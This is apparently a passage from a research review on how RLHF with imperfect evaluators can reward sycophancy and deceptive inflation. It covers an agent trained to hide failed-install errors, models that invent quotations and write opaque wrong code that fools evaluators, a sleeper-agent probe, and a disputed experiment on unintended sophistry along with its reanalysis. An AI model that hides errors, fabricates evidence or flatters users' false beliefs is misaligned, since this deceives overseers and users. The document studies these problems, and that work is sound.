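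A's ability to recognise correct answers gives it no advantage over B on questions too hard for the model ever to answer correctly. On these questions, A can only choose between an assertive wrong answer and a hedged one. With β at 5, the assertive one becomes 82% of the model's answers and approval rises from 55% to 65%, even though every approved answer is wrong.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured a milder version of this problem in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one of its answers, then had human experts check the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. This rate of false trust can rise simply because correct answers are scarcer on harder problems.

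When an evaluator cannot tell good answers from bad, it scores them almost equally, and a slight preference for tone can decide which scores higher. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when rewards nearly tie and nothing restrains the optimisation, a tiny change in reward can switch the policy from one output to another. Xu offers this as an explanation for models that shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones. The penalty in the formula above makes this switch more gradual. If two answers differ by only 0.01 in reward, the odds of the higher-scoring one rise by 5% when β is 5, but by a factor of almost 150 when β is 500.

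### A formal account of sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance rule to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Each response to such a user either agrees or does not. If *p* is the starting probability of agreement, they show that RLHF changes it by

p × (1 − p) × (M-agree − M-correct) / Z,

where M-agree is the average of exp(β × reward) over responses that agree with the user, and M-correct is the same average over those that do not. Sycophancy on that question therefore increases exactly when M-agree is larger. The factor p × (1 − p) means that a model that almost always corrects the user, or almost never does, will change little.

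When β is small, the average rewards for agreeing and corrective responses are enough to tell whether agreement will rise or fall. When β is large, a few very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose that every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth scores 3. The average correction scores only 0.3, so weak optimisation increases agreement. When β reaches 1, the high-scoring corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. Rare high-scoring agreeing responses could have the opposite effect, so the results of a short training run may not hold for a longer one.

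The account also traces the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create it. In the ideal case, in which the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if

average of log(P(rater prefers agreement) / P(rater prefers correction)) > 0,

taken over all such pairs. This differs from asking which response wins more often. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is appalling. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet the average of the logarithms is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. If the reward model cannot reproduce the choices exactly, the bias has to exceed a bound that grows with the fitting error before the result is guaranteed.

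Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer supportive answers or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, but do not test this.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, researchers took factual questions, added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the remark and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer sycophantic more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

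The 30–40% figure may partly reflect a preference for tone rather than for agreement. The researchers obtained the two kinds of response by giving the model different instructions, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored one set higher for its style, including its assertiveness or lack of hedging. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

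λ = (1/β) × log(M-agree / M-correct),

or zero if that number is negative. Among all policies that meet this requirement, the result is the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

Applying the same formula to assertiveness gives a λ of 0.23 for evaluator A. Subtracting 0.23 from the reward of every assertive answer brings assertiveness back to 50%. Correctness rises to 68%, compared with 65% without the penalty, and the false-approval rate ends at about 58% instead of 65%. For evaluator B, λ is 0.25, which cancels the whole difference in reward. The model then learns nothing and correctness stays at 50%, because the penalty removes the evaluator's bias but doesn't supply the knowledge the evaluator lacks.

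To apply the correction to sycophancy, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's errors. The developer must also know which user beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would discourage a model from confirming correct ones. The researchers prove that their correction is the smallest one that works, but they have not tried it in training.

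### When the evaluator cannot see what happened

Evaluator B may be in a hurry, in which case more time or the source text could help. Other evaluators lack information that they couldn't get by being more careful. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system that carries out a task while the evaluator sees only part of what happens, such as a log file. The evaluator assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log, and judges the work by its expected value.

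Every course of events then has a true value and an apparent value, the one that the evaluator expects after seeing the log. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it does not. Lang and colleagues compare a policy with a reference policy and define two failures:

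- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher average apparent value.
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower average true value.

In the second case the evaluator is better informed, but the system has put too much effort into informing them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's.

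"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that ordinary RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, leads to a policy with the highest apparent value, assuming that the same events always produce the same log. If that policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not also have the highest apparent value, then RLHF's policy looks better than the best policy but is worse. The difference between apparent and true value is therefore larger for RLHF's policy. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, RLHF's policy must show at least one of the two failures relative to the best policy, either more overestimation or less underestimation.

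#### Hidden error messages

In the main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The agent can run the second installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages. The log records a successful installation either way. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install CUDA or hid a failed attempt.

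Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11. A visible failure brings it to −4. A hidden failure is worse by an amount that depends on how much the evaluator minds concealment. Suppose that amount is 5, so a hidden failure brings the total to −9. Suppose also that the installation succeeds half the time, and that the evaluator thinks a log mentioning only the drivers has a 20% chance of hiding a failure. The evaluator then values such a log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

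| | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible, true and apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Errors hidden, apparent value | 11 | −1 | 5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. The apparent value rises from 3.5 to 5 while the true value falls from 3.5 to 1, and the average overestimation error grows from 0 to 4. This is deceptive inflation, and it occurs even though the evaluator dislikes concealment and knows it is possible.

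With these values, the agent stops hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 50%. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues observed the behaviour switch at exactly this threshold in simulations.

However, an evaluator's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If CUDA is unlikely to install successfully, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the resulting log looks like a concealed failure to a suspicious evaluator, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt the CUDA installation anyway and leave its errors visible, which is called overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. RLHF will train the agent to produce the long log if the evaluator doubts that silence means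 success. If the evaluator assumes success too readily, the agent will learn to skip the installation, because it will be rated as if it had succeeded.

#### Inflation and false approval

These definitions also apply to the two evaluators above. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the apparent value is the chance of approval, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. Training on B raises this share from 31% to 35%, so it produces deceptive inflation relative to the starting policy. Training on A lowers it from 27.5% to 23%, so it does not produce deceptive inflation, even though A's false-approval rate rises. A rising false-approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that evaluators overrate a model's outputs more than before.

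#### Allowing for what the evaluator cannot see

Developers could try to correct for the missing information by inferring the evaluator's real aims from their choices and what they believed when making them. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. The system then found the best policy in three, but in the fourth it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the system could not infer from the evaluator's choices how much each kind of success was worth. Real evaluators' beliefs would be much harder to describe exactly.

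Lang and colleagues also assume that the log depends only on what happened. They leave aside systems that tell the evaluator about their own results, which are closer to a planner that writes its own risk disclosures.

### Effect size and what the model knows

The theory predicts the direction of a change more easily than its size. Real training uses a limited number of comparisons and stops before it reaches the ideal policy, and the value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. The choice of 5 in the worked example was arbitrary.

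Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly three collections of human comparisons favour agreement with the user. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in the second dataset and −2.3 in the third, so raters do not share one fixed bias.

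A weak preference can have a large effect because the formula multiplies it by β before taking the exponential. In the first dataset, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in which the two answers differed in agreeableness. If a reward model turned this preference into a constant bonus, it would be about 0.35. With β at 5, this bonus would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about six.

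The change was much smaller in the same study's one training experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge whose written criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement; values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

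An increase in sycophancy after training does not prove that the raters preferred it, because biased comparisons are not the only possible cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from the model that wrote its training examples, even when the examples have nothing to do with agreeing. All six alternative methods tested that learn from contrasts between better and worse answers produced at least as much sycophancy as direct preference optimisation. Training on the better answers alone produced less than half the increase. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

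The theory also does not establish whether a model represents its convincing wrong answers as wrong. The formula contains only an output's starting probability and its reward, so it predicts the same change whether or not the model could recognise the error. Deceptive inflation is likewise defined by the evaluator's errors and does not require an intention to deceive. Distinguishing these cases would require other evidence, such as whether the model gives the correct answer when nobody's approval depends on it.

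## An experiment in which approval rose and correctness did not

Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on a stand-in for human judgment would mislead real people. They used reading questions and programming problems with known answers, and compared evaluators' verdicts with those answers before and after training. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2025) later disputed the results in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* after finding faults in the training code.

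### Intended and unintended sophistry

In earlier studies, researchers deliberately steered AI systems towards misleading people. Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive its human subjects. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned "sleeper agents", models that write vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the request. Denison and colleagues trained a model on rewards they had designed to be exploitable. Wen and colleagues call this "intended sophistry", where "intended" refers to the researchers' intentions and implies nothing about the model's.

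In unintended sophistry, the model learns to mislead people even though the reward, the training examples and the prompts are all harmless. Ordinary exploitation of a reward is easier to spot. For example, anyone watching a video-game boat circle endlessly to hit the same target would see that it wasn't playing well.

Researchers who plant a misleading behaviour in a model can study what it looks like and how to detect it, but they cannot learn from that experiment whether normal training would have produced it.

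### Tasks and rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Each question has four possible answers, and three to five people with no time limit determined which was correct. The researchers kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult exercises. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

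Both models had about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered the reading questions, after fine-tuning on 531 example answers with arguments. DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs, after fine-tuning on 2,148 reference solutions. The researchers then trained them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using two different rewards for reading and one for programming:

- **Task-specific reward (reading).** This reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, each with an argument written by a person or by GPT-4.
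- **General reward (reading).** This reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one.
- **Two easiest tests (programming).** A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The programming reward was a substitute for human judgments, because no large enough collection of them existed. In a pilot study, evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, and the researchers designed the reward to imitate this checking. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full set of tests correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

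The imitation was therefore fairly good, but the reinforcement learning on this task used no human verdicts. A developer who had all 34 tests would normally use them. The programming result is best read as evidence about training on the kind of checks people make when short of time.

### The evaluators

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial of ten questions each. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept 10, dropping those who cheated or were careless. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than the original recruits.

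Evaluators judged outputs from the starting model and the trained model on 250 questions in each setup, without knowing which model had produced each output. None saw the same question twice.

Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question. They could see the passage, but reading it at an ordinary pace would take about fifteen minutes, so they had to search it for relevant parts or rely on the model's argument. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

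Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted ratings above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection.

A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and any other verdict $1.50. The programming scheme also depended on confidence:

| Verdict | Full confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | $9 | $4 |
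| Wrong | $1 | $2 |

Answering "unsure" paid $2. A verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong. If an evaluator thinks a verdict has probability *p* of being right, they can expect to earn 1 + 8*p* dollars on average with full confidence and 2 + 2*p* with 75% confidence. Full confidence pays more whenever *p* is above one in six, so evaluators would have earned most by always claiming certainty in the likelier verdict. The researchers wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

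### Results

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 percentage points. In the table, evaluation error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, whether the evaluator approved a wrong output or rejected a correct one.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluation error | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
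| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that the false-approval rate increased "by 24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS. These are percentage points; in relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before in both cases. The increase on QuALITY was 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 points with the general reward.

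The false-approval rate covers only questions that both models got wrong. Each reading question has only two possible answers, so both models must have chosen the same wrong one, and any difference in approval has to come from their arguments. But two wrong programs can fail in different ways, and one may be much closer to correct than the other.

The published figures also reveal where the extra approval came from. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts wrong outputs that were approved twice, and every correct output once, either as an approval or as a mistaken rejection. Therefore

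change in share of outputs both wrong and approved = (change in approval + change in error − change in correctness) / 2.

With the general reward, approved wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points as a share of all answers, which accounts for almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. If correctness stayed level in the other two setups, wrong outputs account for all of the rise there. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points as a share of all answers, while approved correct ones fell by about 4.8. Approval and overestimation both increased in all three setups, so all three fit Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation.

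With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were correct, evaluators approved wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than correct ones. Further training on such verdicts would tend to make the model less accurate.

The evidence is stronger for the increases in false approval than for the 6-point rise in approval. To measure false approval, the researchers selected about 100 questions per setup that both models got wrong. With that many questions, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 13 points, and all three increases are larger. The equivalent margin for approval, with 250 questions, is about 9 points, so the 6-point rise is weak evidence by itself. These margins are rough, because each evaluator judged many outputs and the researchers reweighted the questions to represent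 the whole dataset. The same starting model also had a false-approval rate of 41.0% in one reading setup and 46.7% in the other.

After the AI was trained, evaluators approved more wrong reading answers with 100% confidence. In programming, they approved more incorrect programs mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs.

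### How wrong answers persuaded readers

Both the starting model and the trained model invented quotations, but the trained model's were more convincing. One question was why a doctor could examine a character called Parks without becoming suspicious. The correct answer is that the beings on Parks's planet have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models answered that Parks's disguise was too good.

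The starting model made up a remark by the doctor that ends in nonsense ("You're a human being at all"). The trained model made up a fluent version, in which the doctor pats Parks on the back and calls him a fine specimen of a healthy human being. An evaluator rejected the starting model's answer but accepted the trained model's, commenting that the evidence "directly states that Parks disguise was so good". The invented quotation does not mention a disguise, and a doctor finding a normal human body would fit the correct answer at least as well as the trained model's.

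The trained model could also mislead people with real quotations. In Evelyn E. Smith's story *The Blue Tower*, beings called Belphins govern the Earth. One question was whether the Belphins are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but both models chose the alien race. The starting model supported this answer with a line about how happy everyone is, and an evaluator noticed that the line was irrelevant. The trained model quoted the Belphins' statement that they "come from beyond the stars", which an evaluator accepted.

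This wrong answer is tempting because of how the story ends. The leader of the Belphins turns out to be a single alien living in a tank, and when it dies the others become "inoperant". A person with three minutes to judge the answer might not have reached that passage.

The trained model also contradicted itself less often. When asked how robots in a story feel towards humans, both models chose "neutral", but the correct answer is "protective". The starting model wrote that the robots were "programmed to be kind and helpful to human beings", and an evaluator pointed out that this isn't neutral. The trained model quoted a passage about machines that were predictable, harmless and obedient, and an evaluator called the argument "relevant and logical".

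Another of the paper's examples of consistency, about a survey of librarians that Peter Suber discusses in the book *Open Access*, is less clear. Suber says the survey's chief flaw is "artificiality", because it asked about resources with "abstractly stipulated levels of quality" instead of real journals and ignored the opinions of faculty. The correct answer to a question about Suber's view is therefore that the study was too abstract and opinionated. Both models chose the other answer, that the study supports the claim that librarians will not cancel subscriptions.

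The starting model defended this answer and then criticised the study as too abstract, which left an evaluator unsure. The trained model only listed the study's weaknesses. Its argument was consistent but supported the answer the model had rejected. The evaluator agreed with the model, explaining that "the librarian study was too abstract", which is the correct answer. The evaluator may therefore have approved a sensible argument without checking which answer it supported, or may have recorded the wrong choice.

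Sometimes an evaluator noticed a gap and approved the answer anyway. In one case, the trained model wrongly argued that journals use "green" open access when they let authors pay to make an article free to read. Green open access means depositing articles in a repository. The evaluator wrote that the logic seemed reasonable but the terms needed defining, and approved the answer with 75% confidence.

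### How wrong programs passed

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Training did not use these tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict such tests. A simpler explanation may be enough, which is that if training rewards programs for handling two easy inputs, they will probably handle other easy inputs too.

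The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branches and loops. In one published example, a program receives a list of 1s and −1s and a series of queries, each naming a stretch of the list. For each query, the program has to report whether the whole list could be rearranged so that the numbers in that stretch add up to zero. For positions 2 to 5, this requires at least two 1s and two −1s somewhere in the list.

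The starting model sorted the list and put its test in a short function called "check", which uses only the two numbers at the ends of the stretch and not how many lie between them. Evaluators could easily see the mistake there.

The trained model wrote no helper functions. Its program sorts the queries by where each stretch ends, then moves through the list keeping a running total, with several conditions nested inside loops. Evaluators struggled to follow it and wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

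The published code contains a mistake that a small test could have exposed. It answers "no" to every query whose stretch reaches the end of the list. Given the list 1, −1 and a query covering both numbers, it would answer "no" although they already add up to zero. The evaluators must have either left this case out of their tests or misjudged the correct output.

Evaluators also used shortcuts to find errors, such as looking for code that might read past the end of a list. Such code was common in the starting model's programs but rare in the trained model's. A shortcut could lead evaluators to the right verdict even when their reasoning was wrong. In one example, they rejected a program because they thought a line that looks up the previous item would crash at the start of the list. Python treats position −1 as the last item, so the line would not crash, but the program was incorrect.

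In two of the published examples, the trained model's wrong programs passed far fewer of the official tests than the starting model's, and in two others they passed more. Approval may therefore have risen partly because some wrong programs had come closer to working, but this cannot explain the cases in which people preferred the worse program.

### Checks on the result

A few gullible evaluators could have caused the increase in errors, so the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. With the task-specific reward, 71% of evaluators had a higher error rate on the trained model, as did 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. If training had made no difference, the probabilities of average increases this large would be 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The last figure is borderline because there were only ten programming evaluators.

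Evaluators also did not seem to try less hard when checking the trained model's work. In programming, they took an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs, for the trained model's programs. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, which is weaker evidence because people who always run out of time can't show extra effort by taking longer.

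In the most informative check, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect rewards with the true one, given only for choosing the correct answer or passing every unit test. They trained new versions of the models with this reward, then had people evaluate them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, which suggests that the training procedure itself worked. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate increased far less than with the imperfect rewards.

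The programming version of this check is more convincing than the reading version. Both rewards were based on a program's unit test results and differed only in the number of tests. With the full set, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model had no incentive to improve its argument. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. The reading version therefore removed the reward for persuasion as well as the error in the reward, so it cannot show what would happen if training rewarded both correct answers and good arguments.

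### A detector that did not transfer

If evaluators cannot recognise misleading outputs, a developer might look for signs of them inside the model with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built a probe for sleeper agents from two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the internal activity for one text from that for the other, then measured how strongly this difference appeared when the model wrote code. The probe scored 99.3% at separating the sleeper agents' flawed programs from their sound ones, where guessing scores 50%.

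Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model. They replaced the subtraction with a small neural network and searched over several settings, but even the best version did little better than guessing. A method's success at detecting intended sophistry is therefore poor evidence that it will detect the unintended kind.

A sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour, normal and sabotaging, and its internal activity may differ sharply between them. A model trained on a flawed reward may have only one mode, producing correct and incorrect outputs in the same way. The probe's failure is compatible with this explanation, but it does not show whether the model was unaware of its errors or knew about them and concealed them. A probe trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers might find information that one based on two sentences about helpfulness would miss.

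### Limitations the researchers acknowledge

The experiment covers only short algorithmic programs and questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues expect similar results in open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering, because people's judgments are fallible there too, but they did not test this. They also did not compare evaluators of different abilities or vary the time limits, so the study cannot show how much evaluators would have benefited from extra time or expertise.

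They argue that developers could easily miss the problem in their own models. Developers often discover by reading a few outputs that a model is exploiting its reward, but outputs that mislead other people can mislead developers too.

The evaluators gave only an overall verdict on whether each output was correct. The researchers suggest that more detailed feedback, such as separate judgments on parts of an output, might be harder to exploit.

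## The reanalysis of that experiment, the authors' reply and other evidence

The critics of this experiment had originally planned to extend it by testing whether models would also learn to mislead AI evaluators. They began by rerunning the original training code on the reading questions. The reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had reported, but the critics' trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they supplied answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

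In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) trace this behavior to missing text. They argue that the experiment was too unrealistic to show what standard RLHF does.

### Stories cut short

The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code gave the policy at most the first 482. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but far less than this.

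Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no in about 86–88% of cases, although its instructions set a strict standard for what counted as enough. It chose the right answer from the full stories more than nine times in ten, so it could do the task. At that rate of unanswerable questions, a policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score about 56–57%.

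The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's response, but none of the story. A reward model without the story can learn what correct arguments tend to sound like, but it cannot check a quotation against the text. It is similar to evaluator B in the earlier example, who responds only to tone.

If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always gives the same letter scores 50% on the reading task however well it argues. The original model's accuracy stayed roughly flat, going from about 52% to about 50%. Because that model had little chance to earn reward by being right, its accuracy cannot show how training affects a model that does have that chance.

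The finding that false approval increased is better supported. On questions where both models had chosen the same wrong answer, people who could search the full story still approved the trained model's arguments far more often than the other model's. The missing text may explain why training produced those arguments, but readers found them more convincing regardless.

The programming code had a milder version of the same fault, cutting each prompt to 384 tokens. To see how often this removed part of the problem, Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of each description and checked whether it was still there after the cut. It was missing in roughly 30% of cases according to their detailed account, or about 35% according to their summary. The policy's own programs also had a limit of 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

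A tight length limit may encourage compressed code, which could help explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if length limits explained most of the programming result. The original control experiment supports their caution, because false approval rose far less when the reward came from the full set of unit tests. Both runs probably had the same length limits, and if so, the limits alone cannot explain the difference.

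### A rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, making several changes at once. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and prompted the policy to reason before choosing an answer, instead of answering first and explaining afterwards as in the original experiment.

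| Run | Model | Story | Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | Cut for policy, absent for reward model | Answer first | About 52% → about 50% |
| Rerun with all changes | Llama 3.1 | Full for both | Reason first | 49% → 72% |
| Rerun with the cuts restored | Llama 3.1 | Cut for policy, absent for reward model | Reason first | Stayed near chance |

With all the changes, reward and accuracy rose together. The model also stopped favouring one letter and used A and B about equally often.

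The gain may partly reflect better formatting. The appendix describes accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, not from 49% to 72%, and the post does not explain the difference. A score of 36% is well below chance on questions with two options, which suggests that unfinished answers counted as wrong. The appendix mentions a temporary increase in incomplete answers early in training, because the model sometimes reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning. Learning to finish in time would have raised accuracy even if the model read no better.

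The third run in the table is an ablation, a test that reverses one change to see what it contributed. Chandna and colleagues again left out the text missing from the original experiment, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy was barely above chance, so the large gain depended on the full stories. However, reward and accuracy did not move in opposite directions in this run, although they had in the original experiment.

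Chandna and colleagues attribute the original divergence entirely to the missing text, but the divergence did not return when they removed the text again. Something else they had changed, either the model or the instructions, must also have mattered, and they did not test the two separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, since it would depend on one model or one set of instructions.

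The new instructions describe an automatic check that compares every quotation with the story and labels it as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model not to rely on unverified ones. This change could matter a great deal, because invented quotations were one of the main ways the original model misled people. If the check was active in both reruns, it could have removed much of the reward for inventing quotations, even when the reward model did not have access to the story. The instructions also tell the reward model to give its highest scores to correct answers with correct arguments, which makes it a closer match to R\*, the true reward.

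The reruns also don't test a well-informed policy against a poorly informed evaluator. In one, the policy and the reward model both had the full story. In the other, the policy had a fragment of it and the reward model had none. The untested combination is the concerning one when an AI system knows more about its work than the person approving it. Such a policy would have the information to answer correctly, but it would also have better material for a misleading argument.

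In the ablation, the critics count reward hacking (earning reward in a way its designers did not want) as present only if reward rises and accuracy falls. A policy whose accuracy stays level while its wrong answers become more convincing would not count. Wen and colleagues reported roughly this result in two of their three setups.

Only a study with human evaluators could detect such a change, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also did not rerun the programming task, or the reading task with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why that version of the reading task would escape the same faults. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, which their academic budget could not easily support.

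Their case could still hold if the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved had risen. Suppose it had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because there would have been fewer wrong answers.

### The original researchers' reply

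A longer version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They stand by their conclusion and defend both the cuts and the limited information given to the reward model.

They point out that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software. They add that leading companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others may not. Real training pipelines do have faults like these, but that does not make the experiment a good guide to competent practice. Removing the evidence needed for nearly nine in ten questions is different from cutting the end off an occasional long document. Developers who noticed that their model almost always answered "B" would have reason to stop and investigate.

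The researchers also say that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people in a hurry, who cannot check every answer against a long article. This is their best point, because real evaluators often know less than they need to, and earlier experiments on the same reading questions deliberately gave judges less information than the debaters. However, those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who could challenge a false claim. The human evaluators in the original experiment could search the story for three minutes, while the reward model could not see it at all. The wish to imitate hurried evaluators also does not justify hiding most of the story from the policy.

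Their last defence is that they did not instruct the model to deceive, show it examples of deception or explicitly reward deception, and they regard intention as a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues think the flaws put the experiment closer to intended (deliberate) sophistry. The original researchers have a stronger case here, because if the missing text was a mistake, nobody used it to make the model misleading. They can also fairly say that convincing a reward model that lacked the story did not guarantee convincing people who had it.

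But the reply also says that flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, because the study was meant to be a "model organism", an artificial case built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. This is hard to reconcile with the original abstract, where Wen and colleagues say they studied the phenomenon "under a standard RLHF pipeline". Readers could not judge how standard the pipeline was, because the paper did not mention that the reward model was never given the story. It matters more whether ordinary training would produce the result than whether anyone intended it.

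### Three claims in one dispute

It is possible to accept some of the original conclusions and reject others:

- **The incentive exists.** Training on imperfect approval can reward convincing errors.
- **Ordinary RLHF realises it.** Models trained with competent engineering and typical human feedback do become better at misleading evaluators.
- **The effect has the reported size.** False approval rises by something like 18 to 24 percentage points.

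Both sides accept that the incentive exists. Chandna and colleagues say that it clearly exists in theory and has already affected deployed systems through user feedback. They object that the experiment shows little about feedback from paid annotators, which standard RLHF relies on.

The reading experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes outputs more convincing without making them more correct. The programming experiment is stronger evidence, because most of its prompts were complete and the model could have earned its reward by writing correct programs. But the reward came from two easy tests that stood in for human checking, so this experiment also provides little evidence about human annotators.

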